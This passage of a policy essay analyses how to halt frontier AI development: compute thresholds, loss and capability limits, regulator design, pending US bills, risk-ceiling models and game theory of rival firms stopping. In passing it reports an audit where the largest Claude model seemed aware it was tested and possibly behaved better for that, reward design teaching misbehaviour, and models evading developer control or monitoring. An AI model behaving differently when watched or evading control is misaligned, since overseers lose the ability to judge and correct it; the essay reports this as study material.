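The drafted agreement starts from a much lower limit, but the same arithmetic applies. At this rate, by November 2026 a permitted run of 10^24 operations could match one that took 6 × 10^24 a year earlier, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. After two years, an unmonitored group of 16 chips could do in 50 days what had once taken it five years. The drafters therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well. If those restrictions worked perfectly, the limit would stay effective, but a government could probably hide a few researchers more easily than a few thousand chips.

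The figures for the small group of chips are probably too alarming. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new method makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A small secret project would then gain less than the sixfold rate suggests.

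A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to cross it, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives this as the reason for SB 53's yearly review of its definitions. After a few years, the threshold could cover harmless models that used a lot of computation while missing dangerous ones that used little.

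### Frontier models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

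IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most. The disclosure also advertises that efficiency to investors, but a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have made it.

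On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, which the word "most" allows. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 and that better methods could now produce an equally strong model with about 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the very strongest models, but only barely.

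Anthropic's figure and SB 53 both include reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learnt from text, but not the computation used to run a finished model. A model that reasons for an hour, or works as a team of copies, can solve problems it can't solve in a quick answer. A developer that reached the training limit could therefore keep improving its results by using more computation on each question.

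The compute count for a single training run also leaves out the experiments developers use to find better algorithms. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A training run costing $140 million would be less than 2 percent of that.

### Who may change the number

A body that can change its compute limit can lower it as algorithms improve, but it can also raise it to avoid stopping. If investment in data centres had made stopping the worse choice, as in the earlier example, the body would raise the limit just above the next planned run and let it proceed, without breaking any rule. With a fixed limit, the body would keep its promise, but developers would train equally dangerous models below it as algorithms improved.

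California made its compute threshold hard to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly (2025) recorded that amendments replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, the first of which is due by 1 January 2027. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must aim for definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. All three aims favour counting operations. Only the legislature can act on the report, so lowering the threshold is as hard as raising it. SB 1047 would have been more flexible. Under the text published by the California Legislature, an agency would have had to update the definition every year, with a new board approving each change.

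Legislators could instead write future cuts into the rule at the start. For example, the limit could fall to a sixth of its level each year unless they voted otherwise, so tightening it would not require another vote. The US Congress has tried the same device for budget cuts. Legislators would have to guess the rate of progress, though. After two years, a limit that began at 10^26 would stand at 2.8 × 10^24. If efficiency had risen twelvefold each year, a developer could reach the original capability with a quarter of the compute allowed. If it had risen only threefold, the same capability would take four times the limit, and the rule would also stop much weaker models. Recent events suggest that legislators would guess too low. The research group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development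 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

An indexed limit avoids the guess. The rule would be

limit = original limit / E,

where E is the measured gain in efficiency since the start. To find E, an evaluator could work out how many operations it now takes to match a chosen older model. The limit then follows the evidence without anyone voting on it. But developers hold most of that evidence, and the ratchet effect gives them a reason to hide it, since a company that shows it can train the same model with a sixth of the computation gets a limit six times as strict. Small experiments would also mislead. In Davidson's example, measuring at 10^20 operations would cut the limit by about a tenth, when progress at 10^25 called for cutting it by three quarters. Evaluators with access to a company's large runs would produce a better index.

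Under a one-way rule, a technical body could lower the limit without a vote, but raising it would require one. When a limit is about to stop a valuable project, nearly all the pressure is to raise it, so the rule denies the body the power it is most likely to misuse. The rule can also make mistakes hard to correct. A cautious agency might keep lowering the limit until it covered harmless models, and the politicians who could raise it again might not, for fear of being blamed for a later accident.

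David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in a federal bill would eventually cover far smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, more than ten times what Anthropic says it used for most of its models. A revenue test like California's would address much of the concern about start-ups. The disagreement over how much compute leading models use is harder to settle while most developers keep those figures secret.

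These rules work better together. A schedule could lower the limit by default, a technical body could speed up the reductions if measured efficiency rises faster than the schedule assumes, and any vote to raise the limit could have to wait a year before taking effect, too late to help a run that is ready to start. A legislature could still repeal the whole scheme, but it would have to do so openly.

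### Limits on capability or research

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so a limit based on loss accounts for algorithmic progress, while a limit based on the number of operations does not.

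Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
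| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Because customers don't pay for a low loss, developers could also make their loss look worse at little cost, for instance by changing how they end pretraining. They could lower a capability score only by selling a worse product or cheating on the tests.

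Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. When Anthropic audited four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan rightly calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better because of that.

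A trigger based on a capability score can stop a release or the next training run but not the run that creates the danger, because nobody can measure the score until the model exists. Models also approach the maximum score on individual benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a widely used test, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a limit of 95 percent would never stop anything. Someone therefore has to keep adding harder tests to the index, and the choice of tests affects the score.

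Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be much harder for a company to game. But the company would have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed, which requires the judgement that using a single number was meant to avoid.

Others would limit the computing power used for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of its computation. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computation to the power of 0.45. Under that model, with labour unchanged, the cut would slow progress to (20/66)^0.45,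 or about 58 percent of its former speed.

This limit covers the experiments that a cap on single runs misses, but it also becomes less restrictive as computation grows. If the company's total computation grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on computation has, 20 percent of the new total would exceed 66 percent of the old one. Auditors would also have to decide which work counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen think companies' own logs would not be reliable enough under pressure, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

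Some evidence suggests that a body can fix shares of computation early without losing much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that has to choose constant shares for safety research, capability research and customers before it knows how well safety research will work. In the cases Gan tested, choosing early was only slightly worse than choosing with that knowledge. The exception was when safety research also made models more capable, as a good deal of real safety research may do.

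### The number as a first filter

A compute threshold can be useful even if it doesn't decide whether to stop, because it can exempt small models before anyone spends money evaluating them. Most new models are small, and making their developers wait for a full test would be wasteful. In the numerical example, a model with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous is worth about 18.2 if the developer goes ahead at once and 7.1 if it waits for the test, so waiting would lose about 11 in value. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds for giving the law a clear and narrow scope.

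A compute threshold used as a filter can also help gather evidence for later decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes lawmakers' choice between acting so early that they entrench bad rules and acting too late to prevent harm. SB 53 responds by requiring developers of the largest models to disclose how they assess risk, so that future rules can draw on these disclosures.

If crossing a compute threshold leads only to a report or a test, the body that sets the threshold can keep it low. A threshold of 10^25 operations would catch more harmless models than one of 10^26, but each mistake would lead to some unnecessary paperwork rather than a stopped project. The EU can also add models below its threshold, which gives some protection against dangerous models that even a low threshold would miss. However, someone still has to decide which of the models above the threshold to stop,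 and that person can reconsider in the ways a fixed number was supposed to prevent.

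## Regulatory review and the power to halt

An authority that reviews AI models one by one can use evidence not captured by a compute threshold, such as test results, safeguards and the developer's record. But because it has to consider whatever evidence developers bring, they can persuade it not to halt a model.

In the numerical example, a rule that halts after one warning gets 0 from then on. A reviewer could run a second, independent test first. Half the time this gives an all-clear, which makes going ahead worth +2 again. The other half of the time it gives another warning, which raises the danger to 80 percent and makes going ahead worth −22. Suppose the developer persuades the reviewer to go ahead anyway after a fraction z of these second warnings. The review is then worth

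0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 22 × z = 1 − 11z,

so it does better than the rule only if the developer wins the argument less than once in eleven times.

Reviewers can lose such arguments without being weak or corrupt. In the earlier example with six data centres, stopping after a warning was worth −12 and going ahead was worth −10, so a conscientious reviewer who weighed all the consequences would go ahead.

### A regulator with different priorities

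Economists encountered this problem in monetary policy. A government may want more employment than the economy provides by itself. Once workers have agreed to their wages, surprise inflation makes them cheaper to employ, so firms hire more. But workers learn to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs.

Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a simple version of the model, inflation comes out as

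k/w + ε/(1 + w),

where k is the extra employment the government would like, w is the weight the central banker puts on low inflation, and ε is an unforeseen shock such as a jump in oil prices. The k/w part does nobody any good, because everyone expects it. The ε part is useful, because letting prices rise a little after a shock protects jobs. A larger w shrinks both parts, so Rogoff's best central banker cares more about inflation than the public does but still cares about jobs.

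An AI regulator chosen on this principle would count the harm from a dangerous system as larger than society does. If it counts the harm as H instead of 30, it values going ahead after a warning at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × H. With all six data centres built, it still halts if this value is below −12, which requires H to be above 34. Firms that know this won't build, so a halt after a warning loses nothing. The regulator should also approve a technology that passes a second test, and it will if 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × H is above 0, which requires H to be below 40. A regulator that overstates the harm by between about 13 and 33 percent will therefore halt after a warning even if the data centres are built, and still approve a technology that passes the second test. A regulator that counted the harm as twice its true size would reject technologies worth +2 to society.

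No government could choose a regulator with precisely the right priorities. It can judge a central banker by monthly inflation figures, but when a regulator halts a model, the government may never learn whether the model was dangerous. Many of the people who understand frontier AI have also worked for AI companies or hope to. Long fixed terms, a secure budget and limits on later employment would help, as they do at central banks, but they would also protect a regulator with bad priorities.

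### An override at a price

Delegation also fails if the government can take the decision back on the day of the warning. The government still counts the harm as 30, so it would gain 2 by overruling a halt that stranded the six data centres. But a regulator that nobody can overrule is also dangerous, because it might refuse in an emergency its designers did not foresee.

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann proposed that the government should be able to overrule the central banker, but should face a penalty for doing so. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law took roughly this approach. It let the government set a different objective for the bank for up to a year, but only by a public order, so that voters and markets would know.

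Suppose the government loses 3 by overruling the AI regulator, because it has to justify the decision publicly and loses trust. It then won't overrule the regulator to gain 2 from the data centres. But suppose the regulator counts the harm as 60 while the government counts it as 30, and a pandemic raises the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 40. After a warning, going ahead is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = +5 to the government and −10 to the regulator. The government would then overrule the regulator, since it gains 5 and loses only 3.

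In Lohmann's model, the central banker anticipates being overruled and concedes just enough to prevent it. The AI regulator could do the same by approving two fifths of the proposed use. The government would then gain only 3 from overruling the regulator, no more than it would lose by doing so, and would let the decision stand. This makes overrides rare, so a regulator that no government has ever overruled may still have made large concessions.

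The penalty for overruling a halt has to be large enough to deter the government given the size of the whole industry. If a seventh firm builds a data centre, stopping after a warning is worth −14, and the government gains 4 by overruling the halt. Each firm's decision to build then makes an override more likely for all of them. A penalty fixed when the industry was small could soon be too weak to deter an override, which is a reason to require something that becomes more politically damaging as the stakes grow, such as a recorded vote of the legislature.

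### Powers in force and powers in draft

The European Commission has a formal power to keep a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets it evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce risks that raise "serious and substantiated concern", and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. If the provider disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

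These powers apply to models on the European market. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can cut a developer off from European customers much more easily than it can stop a training run in California. Market restrictions may come too late if the danger is that a system escapes control inside the company.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs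 and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use.

In September, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

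In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

| Proposal or law | Who can halt what | On what finding | Who can reverse it | Status and timing |
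|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | That the step is necessary and appropriate | The Commission or the EU's courts | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency halt | The Secretary or a court | Discussion draft; emergency powers almost at once, most others after 18 months |
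| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator can withhold approval for a release | None, because release needs approval | The regulator or a court | Senate bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government can block a model | That the model is dangerous | The government or a court | House bill, not law |
| White House Accord | Each company can halt its own work | Whatever its controls, audits or board find | The company | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |
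| Amodei's speed limit | The law would delay the use of a new model in AI research | None, because the wait is automatic | The legislature | Outline only; he proposes 60 to 90 days |

None of the American bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

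The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly support for a bill can change. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE as the only one of the three with support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer.

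### Whether these powers would hold

All three American bills depart from Rogoff's advice. They give the power to halt to a department whose main job is to promote American business, led by a Secretary whom the President can dismiss at any time. Such a Secretary is likely to count the full cost of stranded data centres, and may count the harm as less than 30. One practical reason for the choice is that CAISI, the government's existing centre for testing AI models, is already part of the department. But Congress could leave the testing there and give the decision to halt to an independent commission.

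The finding the law requires for a halt matters as much as who makes it. Emergency orders under SAFE would apply when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In the numerical example, the body should halt when it puts the chance of danger at 25 percent or more. If a court read the law as requiring danger to be more likely than not, an order based on a single warning would fail, because the warning would leave the chance at exactly 50 percent. The developer would then go ahead at an expected loss of 10, even if the Secretary wanted to stop it.

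MONITOR avoids much of this difficulty because a company can't proceed until the regulator approves, so a regulator that is unsure can wait. But a slow or understaffed regulator would also hold up safe models, and every delay would give companies another reason to ask Congress for exceptions. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already works. An informal practice like that can stop a release, but a President can drop it without a vote.

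The SAFE draft goes furthest towards controlling development itself. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. This could become something like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, depending on who chose the limits. If companies proposed them and the regulator only enforced them, the companies would choose limits they expected to meet.

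Most of the draft's measures would also start 18 months after it became law. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, reaching a given capability would by then take about a fifteenth of the computation it took when the law passed. Until the measures started, the government would have emergency powers but little of the testing that might help it decide when to use them.

Companies have an interest in how narrowly a law defines the power to halt. In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a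 biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

Under the draft, the department would then ask a judge to block the release. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credited Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but noted that much would depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". A judge is harder to lobby than a Secretary and has no stake in the industry's growth, so a court has some of the independence that Rogoff wanted. But judges have to apply the law as written, and this one would have required them to wait until the danger was close. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’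 approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and strongly agrees with it. None of the three bills in Congress overrides stronger state laws.

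If states remain free to act, a state can still order a halt when the federal reviewer gives way. Suppose a developer could talk each reviewer, federal and state, out of a halt 30 percent of the time. If their decisions were independent, both would give way only 9 percent of the time, just inside the one-in-eleven limit found earlier. But the decisions probably won't be independent, because the same company will make the same case to both. A second reviewer can also block a model that the first was right to approve.

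Liability can put some pressure on developers without officials having to act. The developer in the example bears only 6 of the harm from a dangerous technology. If courts made it bear more than 10, it would choose to stop after a warning, even though other people would still bear most of the harm. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability alone is not enough.

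The Accord adds little power to halt development, though it may produce evidence. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who reports only to a company's board can warn the company but cannot make it stop. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan have the same limitation unless the law gives someone the power to act on their findings.

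Amodei's speed limit applies without any regulatory finding. If a laboratory could build a better research model every 30 days and immediately use it to build the next, it could go through about twelve generations in a year. A 90-day wait before using each new model would cut this to three, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow eight. The wait gives reviewers a fixed period to test each model before developers use it to build another. It would be less effective if developers made each generation a larger advance, which they would have some reason to do.

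### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Even a regulator that nobody can talk out of stopping may have promised too much. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks when a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than a set number of months late. This deadline represents the pressure from a rival who would catch up if development took longer. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which it doesn't yet know when it makes them.

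In the model, a laboratory divides its computation among customers, research on new capabilities and research on safety. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model and dF/dt is how fast it is rising. The term h(F) is the monthly danger from having a model that capable in use, and k(F) is the danger from each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every addition of ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard of that model and of every later one.

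The figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The scenario runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of the accumulated hazard in the last three months. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline allows 12 months of delay. The ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month each.

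### Why the promises can conflict

Without any safety knowledge, simply having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times. Let a be the productivity of that research, with a = 1 for the value that Gan fitted to the scenario. If the laboratory put all its computation into safety, it would add 0.236 × a to S each month. The shortest possible time to reach the ceiling is therefore

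ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 / a months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. The laboratory needs 17.2 / a months of learning, where a is the productivity of safety research relative to the fitted value, so it can meet the deadline only if a is at least 0.57. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the laboratory needs more than 34 months and has to break one of the promises, whatever order it does its research in and however strictly the regulator enforces the rules.

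A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be sufficient, because a laboratory that spent all 30 months on safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that combines safety research with building the model, and calls it learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computation into safety research. It then follows its original development path one year late. By then its computation has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the final model is finished in month 30.

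Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the fitted productivity, it is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Shortest learning time | Can it guarantee both promises? |
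|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34.4 months | No |
| 0.60 | 28.7 months | Unknown |
| 0.69 | 24.9 months | Yes, for 13% of five-year services |
| 1.00 | 17.2 months | Yes, for 4.1% of five-year services |

The last row uses a shorter period of learning, 7.5 months, and leaves some computation for customers. This requires less sacrifice but is riskier, with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Better evidence about safety research is therefore valuable even before anyone has decided how much risk to accept, because it can make it possible to keep two promises that otherwise couldn't both be kept, or reduce the sacrifice needed when they already could be.

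### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the inputs as a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and warns that they are not estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers put the danger far lower, with median answers of 5 to 10 percent.

The 0.57 does not change if the hazard and the ceiling fall together, which is how Gan handles lower estimates. But a regulator might keep the same ceiling whatever the danger turned out to be. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the same formula would require only about six months of learning, and a productivity of 0.21 would pass this test. The conflict between the promises is therefore serious mainly for someone who thinks the danger is large compared with the risk the regulator will accept.

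The result also depends on early safety work remaining useful for later models. If half the knowledge is lost as capability rises, learn-then-replay requires productivity above the fitted value. Amodei's view that current models can teach researchers about controlling stronger ones supports this policy, but it includes no estimate of how much of that knowledge will carry over.

### Which promise gives way

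A ceiling on risk lets the length of the delay vary with what the regulator learns. In the scenario, a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling delays it by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how a laboratory uses its computation keep development on schedule but let the risk vary.

Such rules can increase the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of computation raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. Under the same assumption, making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Amodei's waiting period is a much shorter version of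 this second rule. It is worth having if reviewers and safety researchers use the time well, but could otherwise do harm.

A regulator that has promised both a hazard ceiling and a deadline will probably let the hazard exceed the ceiling when the two conflict. Customers and investors will notice a late model and complain. But assessors can only estimate the hazard, and under pressure they can lower their estimate to just below the ceiling. Under learn-then-replay, the hazard is also closest to the ceiling at the end, when developers have spent the most and a rival may be about to catch up.

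The pressure would start well before then. Customers would lose only 13 percent over five years, but they would receive nothing for the first 30 months, which is longer than a two-year term in the House of Representatives. Gan assumes that the regulator binds itself to the policy and the laboratory obeys. A real government would face an election partway through, when the losses were already clear and most of the benefits were still to come.

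Keeping the ceiling may not be enough either. A hazard of 0.0492 a month, sustained for 30 months, gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay does much better only because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that cares about the total risk should limit it directly, although this faces the same deadline.

Before promising both a ceiling and a deadline for ending a halt, a regulator should state how productive it expects safety research to be, how it will measure that productivity, and which promise it will give up if its estimate is wrong. If the ceiling takes priority, the law should automatically extend the deadline when measured productivity falls short. Developers can then plan for a longer halt, and an official who wants to keep the original date must publicly request an override.

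## Stopping when a rival may not stop

Even a regulator that always enforces its ceiling at home can't order a developer abroad to stop. The earlier example of a less careful rival, in which stopping was worth −15 and going ahead −10, took the rival's decision as given. Suppose instead that the rival faces the same payoffs and hasn't decided either. Each side would rather stop if the other stops, because stopping is then worth 0, but will go ahead if the other does. A body that thinks its rival will stop with probability q values stopping at −15 × (1 − q), which is better than the −10 from going ahead if q is above one third.

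Rivals can keep a promise to stop even if no court can enforce it, but only if each has good reason to expect the other to stop. Whether they have that reason depends heavily on how soon each can see what the other is doing.

### A race that ends late

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology at full speed until they choose to stop, after which they can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, depends only on the more advanced technology. That risk ends once both firms have stopped, but they keep earning profits from what they have already built.

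Suppose two firms are level and one has just stopped. By continuing, the other raises its future profits at some proportional rate, but it exposes all of them to the hazard λ(t). It should stop once

∂ ln π / ∂x ≤ λ(t),

where π is its yearly profit and x is its own technology.

In one example, a firm's market grows at 30 percent a year as its technology improves, and a one-year lead raises its share of customers from 50 to 73 percent. If two firms are level, each gains at a rate of 0.8 a year by continuing development, 0.3 from market growth and 0.5 from taking the other's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40 percent a year, so it matches this gain after about 3.5 years.

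| Where the technology stops | Years | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| If a lead won no extra customers | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound: if the rival had never left the start | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound: if a level rival had just stopped | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither firm would gain by changing only its own. They prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development ends between the two bounds in every equilibrium. A firm that stops after 3.5 years knows that its rival will notice, compare the same two rates and stop too, so neither goes further. Before that date, a firm that sees an equally advanced rival stop does better by continuing for a while and taking the rival's customers.

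Stopping at the upper bound is time-consistent and needs no treaty, but it comes after a 78 percent chance of disaster. When the heads of AI companies offer to pause if everyone else does, the offer would hold without enforcement only if the hazard had already passed that bound. Before then, they might all be better off stopping together, but each would still want to continue once the others had stopped.

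The result also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the technology stays dangerous, stopping no longer removes the risk, and λ′ / (r + λ) replaces λ(t) in the rule, where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. In the example, that expression never exceeds 0.4, so firms that gain at a rate of 0.8 would never stop. Firms that already face a severe danger have little left to protect, so a little more risk matters less to them.

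### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until the news arrives, while the hazard continues. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a race whose hazard of 1 a year is high enough that both firms would stop immediately if each could see what the other was doing. If the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

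If the news travels faster than that, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Each would prefer to stop second, because the second firm keeps any lead it built before it learned that the first had stopped, so both keep developing AI for a while. They stop sooner when news travels fast, because a shorter delay reduces the lead a firm could gain by waiting without reducing the danger of both firms racing.

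The generous fifteen-year limit applies only if each firm is certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a rival that would never stop, regardless of the evidence. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones of trust.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects |
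| Above 17.4% | Can still stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium |

If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time. The thresholds are low only because the race is so deadly. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the same formulas imply that a firm will stop only if the chance that its rival is rational is at least 38 percent.

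Better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day, and each sees an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. A firm could cheat by continuing until it confirmed that its rival had stopped. If confirmation takes more than about 2.3 years, continuing that long is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and the plan can hold. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the risk is low enough to tempt both firms to wait for the other, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can stop first and rely on its rival to follow.

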